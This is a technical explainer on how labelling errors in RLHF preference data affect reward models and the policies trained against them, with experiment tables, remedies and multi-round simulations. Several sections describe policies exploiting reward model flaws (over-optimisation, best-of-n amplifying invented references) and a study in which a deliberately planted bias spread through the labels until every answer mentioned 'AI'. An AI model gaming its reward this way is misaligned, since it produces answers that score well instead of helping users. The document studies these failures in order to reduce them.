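Systematic errors are more misleading because they can reverse the ranking of two models. In the earlier example, 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter answer in each pair, but a habit of picking the longer answer gives it 52% of the labels. A reward model that correctly favours the shorter answer then matches 48% of the held-out labels, while one that has learned to favour the longer answer matches 52%, so a team that chooses the higher-scoring model will choose the biased one.

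If accuracy falls, a team can check whether the model or the new batch is responsible by running the new reward model on the previous week's held-out pairs. If it matches its predecessor's accuracy there, the new batch is probably harder or noisier. The team can then distinguish between these by carefully relabelling a few hundred of the new pairs. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, relabelling 400 pairs will estimate that rate to within about four points. The careful labels also give a direct but rough estimate of the model's true accuracy.

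## Experiments that add errors to preference data

Researchers can check these calculations by adding errors to labels on purpose. They take a set of preference labels, treat them as correct, reverse or replace a known share, train a reward model on the result, and test it on labels they left unchanged. Unlike a team that buys a batch every week, they know which labels are wrong, so they can measure how much the errors worsen the model's performance and how much of that loss a remedy recovers.

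### Replacing labels at random

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the graded comparisons in HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). They trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model on about 8,700 comparisons, after replacing some labels with random draws from the seven possible values. They then measured how often the model scored the better of two answers higher on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench includes many pairs in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted.

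| Labels replaced | Clear preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The figures in the second column are calculated. Only three of the seven possible labels favour the wrong answer, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about one in nine. "25% noise" is therefore much milder in this study than in many other papers, where it means that 25% of labels are reversed.

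Afsharrad and colleagues describe the result at 25% as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points. A second experiment gives some idea of how much of that drop is chance. They moved a share of the labels one step up or down the scale, and RewardBench scores were 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6% as that share rose from 25% to 100%. Changing every label can't plausibly be better than changing three quarters of them, so scores evidently vary by almost four points from run to run. The first experiment's drop at 25% could be mostly luck, but its steady decline at higher error rates could not.

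The paper calls these one-step moves "systematic shift noise", which is misleading because each label was as likely to move up as down. One step can turn a slight preference into a tie, but never into a preference for the other answer. The experiment shows that a reward model tolerates raters who use the scale loosely, but it didn't test the effect of raters who always pick the longer answer.

To remedy this, they propose a loss that learns from the data how large a score gap separates "slightly better" from "better". Older methods set those gaps by hand. With clean labels, a reward model trained with the new loss scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best of three older losses. They tested only their own loss on labels with added errors, so it is unknown whether it handles noise better than the older ones.

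### Reversing a quarter of the labels

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared reward models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and with their own Bayesian method after reversing 25% of the labels. They trained two Google models, Gemma and Gemma 2, each with about 2 billion parameters, on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from a public collection. The Bayesian method builds each score from about a thousand features that can only add to it. It pushes most of these features towards zero and treats both the features and their weights as uncertain. The table gives accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs.

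| Base model and comparisons | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, 25% reversed | Bayesian, clean | Bayesian, 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 77.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 77.4% |

The flips lowered the ordinary model's score by 2 to 3 points and the Bayesian model's by 1 to 3. The Bayesian model already had most of its lead with clean labels, so the method seems to improve the reward model in general and make it only slightly more tolerant of noise. It also trained with a learning rate five times the baseline's, which may explain part of the lead. The benefit looks bigger at higher noise rates. Duan and colleagues report that, with 40% of labels reversed, the method improved on the ordinary model by up to 16.7% and scored close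 to an ordinary model trained with 10–20% reversed.

These figures allow a rough test of the theory. Reversing 25% of labels should leave each with a quarter of its information, so 400,000 labels with this error rate should be about as informative as 100,000 clean ones. Interpolating between the clean results for 40,000 and 400,000 labels gives an expected accuracy of about 70.1% for Gemma and 75.3% for Gemma 2. The measured accuracies are 69.5% and 74.5%, slightly lower but within the one-point margin of error.

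Flipped labels sometimes did more damage on pairs unlike the training data. With 40,000 comparisons, they lowered the ordinary Gemma 2 model's score by 3 points on held-out pairs from the same collection and by 8 points on RewardBench, from 75.7% to 67.5%. With 400,000 comparisons, the RewardBench score fell by only about a point. The larger loss with less data is a concern for small weekly batches, because a policy's answers drift during training away from those the raters saw.

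### Errors concentrated on some items

Two papers by the same group compare the effects of giving every item the same chance of a wrong label and of varying that chance between items. Both use three public datasets of answers rated individually, reduce the ratings to good or bad, and add a small network to an existing reward model built on Llama 3.

In the optimal-transport paper, Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the good labels and 20% of the bad ones, regardless of the item. For *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the clean labels and used its score for each answer to set the chance of flipping that answer's label. The table shows $R^2$ on clean test data, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every answer the average rating.

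| Flips and training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every item: ordinary | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Same rate for every item: optimal transport | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Rate varies by item: ordinary | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Rate varies by item: optimal transport | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Rate varies by item: CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Item-dependent errors did far more harm to ordinary training on HelpSteer but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The comparison is rough because the average flip rates in the two papers may differ.

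The added errors probably hurt HelpSteer most because its labels are lopsided. The published errors and $R^2$ values imply that about one test answer in ten belongs to the smaller class. If the training data has the same split, reversing 20% of labels in both classes wrongly moves 18% of all answers into the smaller class, while only 8% remain there correctly. About 70% of the labels in that class are then wrong, although only 20% of all labels are. A team that asks raters to flag rare faults, such as dangerous advice, can expect the same effect.

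$R^2$ also overstates the damage to ranking. A model trained on labels with 20% flips learns to predict 80% for a certainly good answer and 20% for a certainly bad one. On a dataset as lopsided as HelpSteer, that alone lowers $R^2$ from 1 to about 0.56, although the model still ranks every good answer above every bad one. Part of the improvement in $R^2$ from the remedies therefore comes from correcting the size of the scores, not their order. Neither paper reports a model trained on labels without the added errors, so the share of the loss that the remedies recover can't be calculated.

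Errors do more harm when they are concentrated. Suppose 12% of the labels in a batch are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across all items, the score gaps only shrink, as described earlier. If they all fall on one fifth of the items, such as questions about medicine, 60% of those labels are wrong and the reward model learns to prefer the worse answers to those questions.

The harm done by a group of weak raters depends partly on how the work is assigned. Suppose a fifth of the raters get 60% of their labels wrong. If the labelling website assigns items at random, their errors spread over the whole batch and do about as much harm as flipping 12% of the labels at random, unless these raters share a shortcut such as picking the longer answer. If the supplier sends all the medical questions to that group, their errors are concentrated in one topic, which is the bad case above. None of the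 2026 experiments described here simulated such a group.

Most experiments reverse labels at random because this takes only a few lines of code. A single number describes the errors, so results from different papers are comparable, at least in principle. Duan and colleagues call it a standard protocol. To concentrate errors on certain items, researchers need a theory of which items people get wrong, and to concentrate them on certain raters, they need a dataset that records who made each label. The results about flips in the previous section also mostly assume a uniform error rate, so theory can predict the outcome of a uniform experiment but not of the others.

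### From the reward model to the policy

If a reward model loses three points of accuracy, how much that matters depends on what happens to a chat model trained against it. Fewer experiments measure this effect than measure reward model accuracy alone.

In both papers, Pan and colleagues trained chat models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each by its score relative to the others. Another language model then judged whether the trained models answered harmful requests safely. These are the shares of safe answers for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model, after training with reward models that had item-dependent errors.

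| Reward model's training | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% |
| Optimal transport | 72.7% | 43.2% | 66.1% |
| CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% |

On the safety dataset used for these reward models, CleanRM's $R^2$ was only 0.03 higher than optimal transport's, but its policy's share of safe answers was 7 to 9 points higher.

The relationship is not stable, though. In the optimal-transport paper, with an older Qwen model and uniform flips, a similar improvement in fit over ordinary training raised safe answers by only 2 to 5 points. The prompts are all harmful, so they don't test whether the policies also began to refuse harmless requests. And without a policy trained on clean labels, or a score for the untrained starting model, we can't tell whether the noisy reward model made its policy worse or just improved it less.

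Older evidence is mostly consistent with this. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained one chat model separately against each of four reward models of about 7 billion parameters, without adding errors. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 78% on a cleaned version of Anthropic's test data, and the more accurate ones produced policies with higher automatic quality scores on the mixed test. But on helpfulness questions, a reward model with 71% accuracy produced a slightly better policy than one with 80%.

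### Why small errors grow under optimisation

Accuracy on held-out pairs is an average over ordinary answers, whereas optimisation selects for the highest-scoring answers, which are often very unusual.

Suppose one answer in a hundred contains invented references, and the reward model wrongly scores such answers above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one of these answers, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most two points. Now suppose a team uses best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the team keeps the one with the highest score.

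| Answers sampled per prompt | Chance that the chosen answer has invented references |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 405 | 98% |

Reinforcement learning can spread a flaw further because each update makes high-scoring answers more common. If flawed answers score highly, a flaw that began in 1% of answers can end up in most of them unless the penalty for diverging from the starting model prevents this.

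Random flips can teach a reward model to prefer a rare flaw, because they average out only for things the raters saw often. Suppose a flaw appears in just three training comparisons and careful raters would reject it each time. If 25% of labels are reversed, the labels favor the flaw in at least two of the three about 16% of the time. If it appears in thirty comparisons, they favor it in a majority less than 0.1% of the time. This exaggerates the risk, because a real reward model also learns from similar pairs. Still, a large model learns a great many rare features, and a policy will find the few it has learned backwards, which barely affect accuracy because they are rare.

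Accuracy also counts small and large errors the same. On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues' ordinary reward model made 433 mistakes, scoring the wrong answer higher by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. A model trained with their loss made 282 mistakes, with an average margin of half a point. Some of the difference in margin arises because their loss keeps all scores within a narrower range. But for the ordinary model, a 20-point error means near certainty about the wrong answer, and training a policy on its scores would push the policy toward that answer.

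Duan and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled up to 405 answers, used each reward model to pick one, and scored that answer with a larger reward model standing in for human opinion. The reward models' scores for their own picks rose steadily as the number of samples grew. The ordinary reward model gave its picks the highest scores, but the larger model scored those picks lowest. Duan and colleagues describe no added label flips in this test, so the faults already in the data and the model were enough to cause this mismatch.

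In 2023, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, reversed 25% of its labels, and trained small reward models on them. They then optimised against the small models' scores by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. A single reward model suffered from over-optimisation. Training several copies from different random starting points and combining their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest, practically eliminated the problem for best-of-n sampling, with or without the reversed labels, and reduced it for reinforcement learning. Combining copies works because they tend to disagree on answers unlike the training data, which is where errors grow. It should do little against a shortcut that most raters share, since every copy learns the same bias. The models were tiny by today's standards, and the test would be worth repeating on current ones.

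### Remedies, step by step

Softening the labels is the cheapest remedy. Ordinary training treats every choice as certain, so the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens. Label smoothing lowers the target from 100% to, say, 90%:

$$\text{loss} = -0.9\,\log P(\text{chosen answer}) - 0.1\,\log P(\text{rejected answer})$$

The smoothed loss is smallest at a score gap of 2.2, and any wider gap raises it, so one wrong label can't push two scores arbitrarily far apart. But smoothing treats right and wrong labels alike. In Duan and colleagues' runs on Gemma with 25% of labels reversed, it was no better than ordinary training on held-out pairs (65.7% against 66.0% with the smaller dataset, 68.5% against 69.5% with the larger). On RewardBench, it was better in three of four set-ups. One of these results is hard to believe and probably reflects chance variation in benchmark scores, since the smoothed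 model scored 65.8% with the reversed labels and 61.1% without them.

A version that uses more information sets the target by how strongly the rater preferred the answer, for example 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for the weakest preference. A similar method multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, so that a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. Many labelling websites already collect these strength ratings. Afsharrad and colleagues tested both methods as baselines, but only with clean labels.

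The optimal-transport method gives suspicious labels no weight at all, and it decides which ones are suspicious in each training step:

1. It represents every answer as a list of numbers, so that similar answers lie close together.
2. The current reward model predicts a score for each answer in the training batch.
3. The method works out the cost of pairing each label with each prediction, which is high if the two answers are unalike or if the label contradicts the score.
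4. It finds the cheapest set of pairings that covers only part of the batch, 80% if the estimated share of wrong labels is 20%, and leaves the rest out.
5. The reward model learns from the pairings that remain, and the process starts again.

Most of the improvement on HelpSteer came from leaving labels out. Matching every label by score alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.12. Allowing the method to leave some labels out raised this to 0.28, and also using the similarity of the answers raised it to 0.31. The method does best when the share it leaves out is close to the true share of wrong labels, so a poor estimate of that share makes it less accurate.

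Wang, Zheng and colleagues took a related approach in 2024, in the second part of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*. They trained several reward models on the same data and measured the strength of each preference by the average gap between the models' scores for the two responses. They treated a label as probably wrong when the scores clearly favored the other response. They could then reverse those labels and soften the labels of near-ties. This is fast because no one has to review the pairs, but like other automatic corrections, it can reverse the labels of careful raters with unusual tastes.

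CleanRM asks for a little human work instead, in the form of the small clean set described earlier. With its help, a small network estimates two numbers for each answer, the chance $\mu$ that a good answer gets a bad label and the chance $\nu$ that a bad answer gets a good one. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss, which for an answer labelled good is

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\times\text{loss for good} - \mu\times\text{loss for bad}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

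The formula for an answer labelled bad swaps $\mu$ and $\nu$. If $\mu$ is 10% and $\nu$ is 30%, a good label has a weight of 1.17 and a bad label 1.5, and the opposite label gets a small negative weight in each case. Bad labels count for more because raters seldom give them to good answers. On HelpSteer, ordinary training had an $R^2$ of −0.19. CleanRM raised this to 0.10 with a single flip rate and to 0.34 with a rate that varied by item, so varying the rate accounted for a little under half of the gain.

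### Which remedies fit in a week

Softened or weighted labels take no extra time. Duan and colleagues' Bayesian method lengthened training by 8% for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and by about 1% for an 8-billion-parameter one, which took just under 12 hours to train. An ensemble of five such models needs five times the computation, though a team with enough hardware can train them in parallel overnight. The optimal-transport method trains only a small network on top of a fixed model, so it should also be quick, although Pan and colleagues warn that the matching takes more computation than ordinary training at very large scale.

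The clean set is the slowest part because people have to make it. Pan and colleagues used 5%, but about 3% gave most of the benefit, and the method still worked with 1% on two datasets. For a batch the size of Meta's last, 1% is about 2,500 comparisons, or 83 hours of checking at two minutes each. Two people could do that in a week, starting as soon as the policy has generated its answers and before the main labels are ready. A team would first have to adapt CleanRM to pairwise comparisons. It would also need new clean labels as the policy changes, since flip rates estimated on short, simple answers may not fit long ones.

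If a team tries only one of these methods, softened labels based on the raters' own strength ratings seem a sensible choice, since a failed experiment would use only one training run. A small clean set is more useful over several rounds, because the team can use its careful labels to measure the raters' error rate even if the correction method disappoints.

### What simulated errors leave out

Tired raters make more mistakes on subtle pairs than on obvious ones, but random flips affect both equally often. A reversed label on an obvious pair is easy to detect because it contradicts the reward model's confident prediction. Methods that look for surprising labels therefore detect errors more easily in these experiments than they would in a real batch. CleanRM's item-dependent flips are more realistic, but a reward model's scores determined them, and a similar network had to detect the pattern.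 Human mistakes may not follow a pattern that such a network can learn.

Swapping labels at random doesn't create every kind of fault found in real preference data. For example, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to re-examine Anthropic's public data and found pairs with two identical answers, pairs with one empty answer, and pairs in which the preferred answer was toxic.

The "clean" labels contain errors too. Before adding any noise, Pan and colleagues checked their datasets with a program that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, which they considered low enough to ignore. But GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels, so a "correct" label in that dataset is one that agrees with a 2023 chat model.

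If the existing errors are random, they don't invalidate the comparison. Suppose that 17% of the original labels are wrong, as the agreement figures for Stiennon and colleagues' raters might imply, and that researchers reverse another 25% at random. About 34% of the labels are then wrong, and each label carries a quarter of the information it had before, the same proportion as if the original labels had been perfect. But the experiment measures only the damage from the added errors, because the baseline already includes the damage from the first 17%.

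Systematic errors already in the data are harder to account for than random ones. Randomly flipping labels shrinks every score gap, including the undeserved bonus a reward model gives to long answers, so adding noise can make a biased model slightly less biased. Test labels held out from the same dataset share the bias, so a remedy that preserves the bonus will appear to have recovered the true preferences.

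A laboratory that collects labels weekly could run the experiment with raters' real errors. It could have careful raters relabel a few thousand comparisons from one batch with no time limit, train one reward model on the original labels and another on the new ones, and compare the resulting policies. It could also train a third reward model on the new labels after randomly flipping as many of them as the original raters got wrong. The gap between the first and third policies would show how well random flips approximate real errors.

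## How errors carry from one round to the next

The experiments with added errors covered a single round of training. In weekly rounds, the policy trained on one batch also writes the answers for the next, so a fault that raters reward one week can appear in most of the answers they compare in later weeks.

### The path of a bad batch

Suppose a supplier brings in new raters for the second week, and they don't open links. Answers with impressive but invented references win many comparisons, so the reward model learns to score answers with references higher, and the policy learns to add them. In the third week, nearly every answer has invented references. Raters usually see two answers with the same fault and choose between them on other grounds, so the new labels do little to correct the reward model.

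Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, traced a similar fault from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model so that, on prompts containing "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse answers did not. A stronger language model ranked the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt became a pair. In 41% of pairs only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The reward model trained on these pairs scored the answer mentioning "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. During reinforcement learning, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

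The labels in this experiment were not mistakes. When the judge compared two similar answers, it preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. The word received a bonus because it usually appeared in the better answer. Hahm and colleagues created that link on purpose, so their results show how a fault spreads once the labels favour it, not how often this happens. Labels that wrongly reward invented references should give a reward model the same kind of signal, but this is an inference.

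The amount of information the next batch gives about a fault depends partly on how common the fault is in the new policy's answers. A comparison is informative only if exactly one of the two answers has the fault. If a share $f$ of the new policy's answers have it, then a share $2f(1-f)$ of the pairs drawn from that policy are informative. The last column gives the informative share when each new answer is paired with one from an older policy that has the fault in 10% of its answers.

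| New policy's answers with the fault | Useful pairs, both answers from the new policy | Useful pairs, one answer from each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 82% |
| 98% | 4% | 88% |

With the fault in 98% of answers, a batch of 10,000 comparisons from the new policy alone contains only about 390 that could correct it. Adding the older policy raises this to about 8,800. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar practice at Meta, where the team sampled answers from both the new chat model and the previous one in the next annotation round to compare the two at no extra cost and to increase variety. But the extra pairs help only if the raters have started to notice the fault. If they still don't open links, the same pairs strengthen the bonus.

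Hahm and colleagues also tried existing remedies, including repeated rounds of labelling and training. None fully removed the bias without making the answers worse, so the next week's labels may not fix such a fault.

There is less evidence that ordinary labelling errors build up over rounds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that changes in a rater's condition during a session distort labels, and that the distortion lasts through reward modelling and later training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) states that errors from noisy labels can accumulate when a team repeats direct preference optimisation and penalises each round's model for its distance from the previous round's model. This mechanism is plausible because a policy can move a little in the wrong direction each week without being penalised for the total distance.

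Some evidence comes from image generators. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), researchers repeatedly retrained a generator on its own images after a selection step that stood in for people's preferences. With uncorrupted selection, the generator gradually produced more airplanes, the most preferred kind of picture. With corrupted selection, the average reward fell from round to round, but the images did not get noticeably worse, so a check on picture quality would have missed the problem. The corrupted choices included deliberate attacks, which are more damaging than a tired rater's mistakes.

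Checks on the labels can also carry errors forward. Suppose a team uses last week's reward model to discard suspicious labels from this week's batch. If the old model rewards invented references, the filter will remove labels from raters who open the links, though those labels could correct the model. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) avoids a related problem. An ensemble of reward models labels the prompts on which its members agree and sends the rest to a more reliable judge. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the reward models learn only from the judge's, because training them on their own labels would gradually corrupt them. The paper gives this as a reason for the design but does not measure how fast the corruption would set in.

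### Records from Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's experiment with fresh and old answers, described earlier, is the best evidence from real raters that updating the policy helps. Bai and colleagues ran it because their first comparison was unfair. In that comparison, the policy with fresh data had about 20% more labels and better training settings. The controlled experiment removed both advantages but not the change in the raters mentioned earlier. Experienced raters may also have steered their conversations towards more unusual subjects.

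The winning policy's data also combined about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages. The experiment therefore supports mixing old and new labels but doesn't show how a policy trained on the newest labels alone would have done. The raters who judged the result came from the same pool as those who supplied the labels, a risk that Ziegler and colleagues warned about.

Bai and colleagues also tested how far a policy could exploit the errors in one set of labels. They randomly split the data they had collected before the weekly updates in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score its answers. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to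 exploit mistakes specific to one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

This test needs no new labels, but it detects only errors that differ between the halves. Random slips do, but a preference for invented references would appear in both halves and raise both scores together. Bai and colleagues also warn that the two reward models may fail in the same way. A team with weekly deliveries could split by week instead, training one reward model with the newest batch and one without it, then optimising against the one that includes it. If the scores diverged much earlier than in previous weeks, the new batch would be worth checking. Some divergence would be normal, since the other reward model was not trained on the newest answers.

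Meta's record is longer, with fourteen weekly batches. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of this data. Accuracy generally rose as they added data and showed no sign of levelling off with all the batches included. If each batch had passed serious errors to the next, accuracy should have levelled off or fallen, so this is mildly reassuring. But the test labels came from the same raters as the training labels, so a habit the raters shared could have raised the measured accuracy. Each week also added both more labels and newer answers, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

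Meta's batches grew over time, which affects how much one bad week would matter. By the end, the first batch made up 0.4% of the pool, so its errors would have had almost no weight in the final reward model. From the seventh week on, each new batch made up between 18% and 30% of the pool when it arrived, enough for a bad delivery to do damage. Errors in the first batch could still have affected later ones, because it was the first evidence about Meta's own chat model, and any fault that the early policies picked up from it could have appeared in the answers that raters compared in later weeks.

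Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model from these fourteen batches, or about one for every three. The team trained the third version only on the best answers sampled from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. From then on, the team included the best answers from all earlier versions, which Touvron and colleagues say largely fixed the problem. They judged the decline by reading samples and published no figures for it. Forgetting caused the decline, not bad labels, but the case shows that training only on the latest material can make a model lose abilities that nobody is checking for.

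The team also scored its policies with a second reward model trained on public preference data. Other people had labeled that data, so the comparison could have revealed a habit peculiar to Meta's raters, which a random split of Meta's own data could not. The team saw no divergence between the two models' scores and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

### Simulations of repeated rounds

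In simulations, researchers can vary how each round uses the previous ones. Wolf and colleagues' four-round simulation, described earlier, used a chat model with 410 million parameters. In place of raters, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts a round. The reward models trained on those labels had 70 or 160 million parameters. The researchers ran most set-ups eight times with different random seeds. They added no label errors, so their results cover only staleness and over-optimisation.

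One study compared three ways of training each reward model: on the newest batch, on all the batches so far, or on a sample from all of them that was no larger than one batch. All three did much better than a single round. Pooling everything was clearly best, and the sample was only slightly better than the newest batch. Since the sample and the newest batch were the same size, most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more labels. The results also mean that labels up to three rounds old were still useful, although the study covered only one month and the models were tiny.

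Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not match pooling the labels when the reward models were small. With larger reward models, taking the average or minimum of their scores came close. This could suit a team that can't keep retraining on a growing pool, but the team would have to run every old reward model while training the policy.

The model each round started from also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the same initial model every time, over-optimisation shrank from round to round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the new labels were error-free and compared its own latest answers. Its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had also made its answers less varied, which fits the arithmetic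 above, since raters can't correct a fault that both answers share.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger simulation, run at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter model and up to 200,000 comparisons. The simulated rater turned a much larger reward model's scores into probabilities and drew each choice at random from them, so it was inconsistent on near-ties but took no shortcuts. One version collected all its labels on the initial policy's answers. A second retrained the reward model and policy from scratch on all the labels so far after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both after every 64. The second and third did much better than the first.

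Fewer than 20,000 labels can match 200,000 collected the old way. The version that achieved this updated after every 64 comparisons, but it also collected labels only for the pairs whose outcome its reward model predicted with the least certainty, so the tenfold saving cannot be credited to fresher labels alone. With continuous updating, performance also collapsed after some number of batches, even though no labels were mistaken, until the researchers added a small positive constant to the training signal.

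A team that retrains from scratch on the whole pool can undo an error by deleting the bad batch and running the training again. This doesn't work if the team updates the same models every 64 comparisons, because a bad label will already have changed the policy that wrote all the later answers. The team also can't check each set of 64 comparisons before the next update.

Only one of these simulations used unreliable labels throughout. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models to supply both the example answers for a larger model's initial training and the comparisons that followed. In each round, the larger model wrote new answers, a small model compared them, and the larger model trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation. The rounds brought little or no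 improvement, and sometimes the model got worse. The same procedure did improve the model when the comparisons were error-free.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty for straying from the starting model. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty led to over-optimisation. A strong penalty prevented this but also kept the model from unlearning mistakes it had picked up from its example answers. The schedule may also have contributed. Each round continued from the previous policy and trained only on the newest comparisons, and these options did worst in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

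In one study, researchers had more success using comparisons to repair the example answers than using them for direct preference optimisation. If a small model rated a larger model's answer above the existing example, they replaced the example, then retrained the larger model on the repaired set. The larger model improved from round to round. The method also beat direct preference optimisation when people working under time limits supplied the examples and comparisons. It may work partly because the errors stay in a dataset, where later comparisons can correct them, instead of accumulating in the model.

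None of these simulations put one bad batch among several good ones, which is the case a buyer is most likely to face.

### Four weekly batches

Suppose a team has four weekly batches of 10,000 labels. In one of them 30% of the labels are wrong, and in the others 15%, and the errors are random. Pooling gives 40,000 labels with 18.75% errors. For near-ties, the information formula from the section on theory extends to a mixed pool. If batch $i$ has $n_i$ labels and error rate $e_i$, the pool is worth

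$$\frac{\left(\sum_i n_i(1-2e_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i}$$

error-free labels. The last column of the table shows the score gap that the labels would imply for a pair whose true gap is 2.20, which means that 90% of careful raters would prefer the same answer.

| Training data | Wrong labels | Worth in error-free labels | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four batches | 18.75% | 15,625 | 1.10 |
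| Latest batch alone, if good | 15% | 4,900 | 1.27 |
| Latest batch alone, if bad | 30% | 1,600 | 0.66 |
| The three good batches | 15% | 14,700 | 1.27 |
| All four, a bad label counting 0.57 | 17.4% | 16,300 | 1.16 |

Pooling the batches is more than three times as useful as training on the latest batch alone, even when the latest batch has a lower error rate. It also keeps the scale of the scores steadier. If a team trained on each batch separately, the score gap for the same pair would fall from 1.27 to 0.66 in the bad week and then return to 1.27. With the same penalty for straying, training would push the policy about half as hard that week for no good reason.

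The pool with the bad batch is also slightly better than the pool without it. A batch with random errors starts to hurt this pool only when more than about 34% of its labels are wrong. Weighting labels by quality improves the pool by only about another 4%, and the team would have to relabel a sample from each batch to estimate the weights. The gain hardly justifies the effort unless the team needs the sample anyway.

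These figures were calculated as if old labels were fully relevant. If a quality difference shows up only $r$ times as strongly in comparisons of older answers, and the latest batch is good, equal pooling is still better than using the latest batch alone as long as $r$ is above about 0.39. Nobody has measured $r$ for a real weekly project, but pooling worked in the simulated rounds, which suggests that $r$ stays above that level for a few rounds.

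When errors are systematic, a bad batch may be worth leaving out. Suppose that in the latest batch, raters pick the longer answer without reading on 30% of comparisons. The longer of two equally good answers then gets 65% of the labels in that batch. A reward model trained on that batch alone would learn a length bonus of 0.62. Pooling it with three batches free of the habit reduces the bonus to 0.15, but the policy can still learn to exploit it. Leaving out the bad batch is probably better here, because doing so loses only some precision.

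### Waiting for checks or training at once

In the example, a team that holds back the newest batch for a week trains on the other three, which are worth 14,700 error-free labels. Adding the newest batch unchecked raises this to 19,600 if the batch is good and 15,625 if it is bad. When errors are random, using the batch immediately is therefore better in both cases, even before counting the value of fresh answers. The team can still remove or downweight the batch's labels later, provided that it retrains from scratch each round.

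Waiting is more useful against shared habits, which a policy can amplify before anyone notices them. This is why the researchers in 2019 discovered the copying problem too late. Some habits are quick to find. Among 10,000 comparisons, chance would typically move the share won by the longer answer by about half a percentage point, so a jump from 50% to 65% would be obvious within minutes of delivery. The same check works for formatting, references and the number of copied sentences. It works only for habits that someone has thought to count, and a jump can have a harmless cause, such as a new kind of prompt that needs longer answers.

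There is more published evidence on the harm from delaying labels than on the harm from using unchecked ones. Anthropic's comparison and the simulations all show a benefit from fresh labels, and Asghari and colleagues report that the benefit grows as the interval between updates shrinks. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of constant unreliability in unchecked labels over several rounds. None of these researchers held a batch back until someone had checked it, or weighted whole batches by quality, so the case for either practice rests on calculations like the ones above.

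Meta's schedule is a compromise between checking labels and keeping answers fresh. It collected labels weekly but trained a new policy only about every three weeks. Reviewers on this schedule can finish checking two of every three batches before training, so only the newest goes in unchecked, but raters spend up to three weeks comparing answers from the same policy. A team that wants fresher answers could train a provisional policy on the unchecked labels, use it only to write answers for the next batch, and retrain from the initial model once the checks are done. It should pair some of the provisional answers with answers from an older policy, so that raters can still see the difference if the new policy has learned a fault from the unchecked labels.
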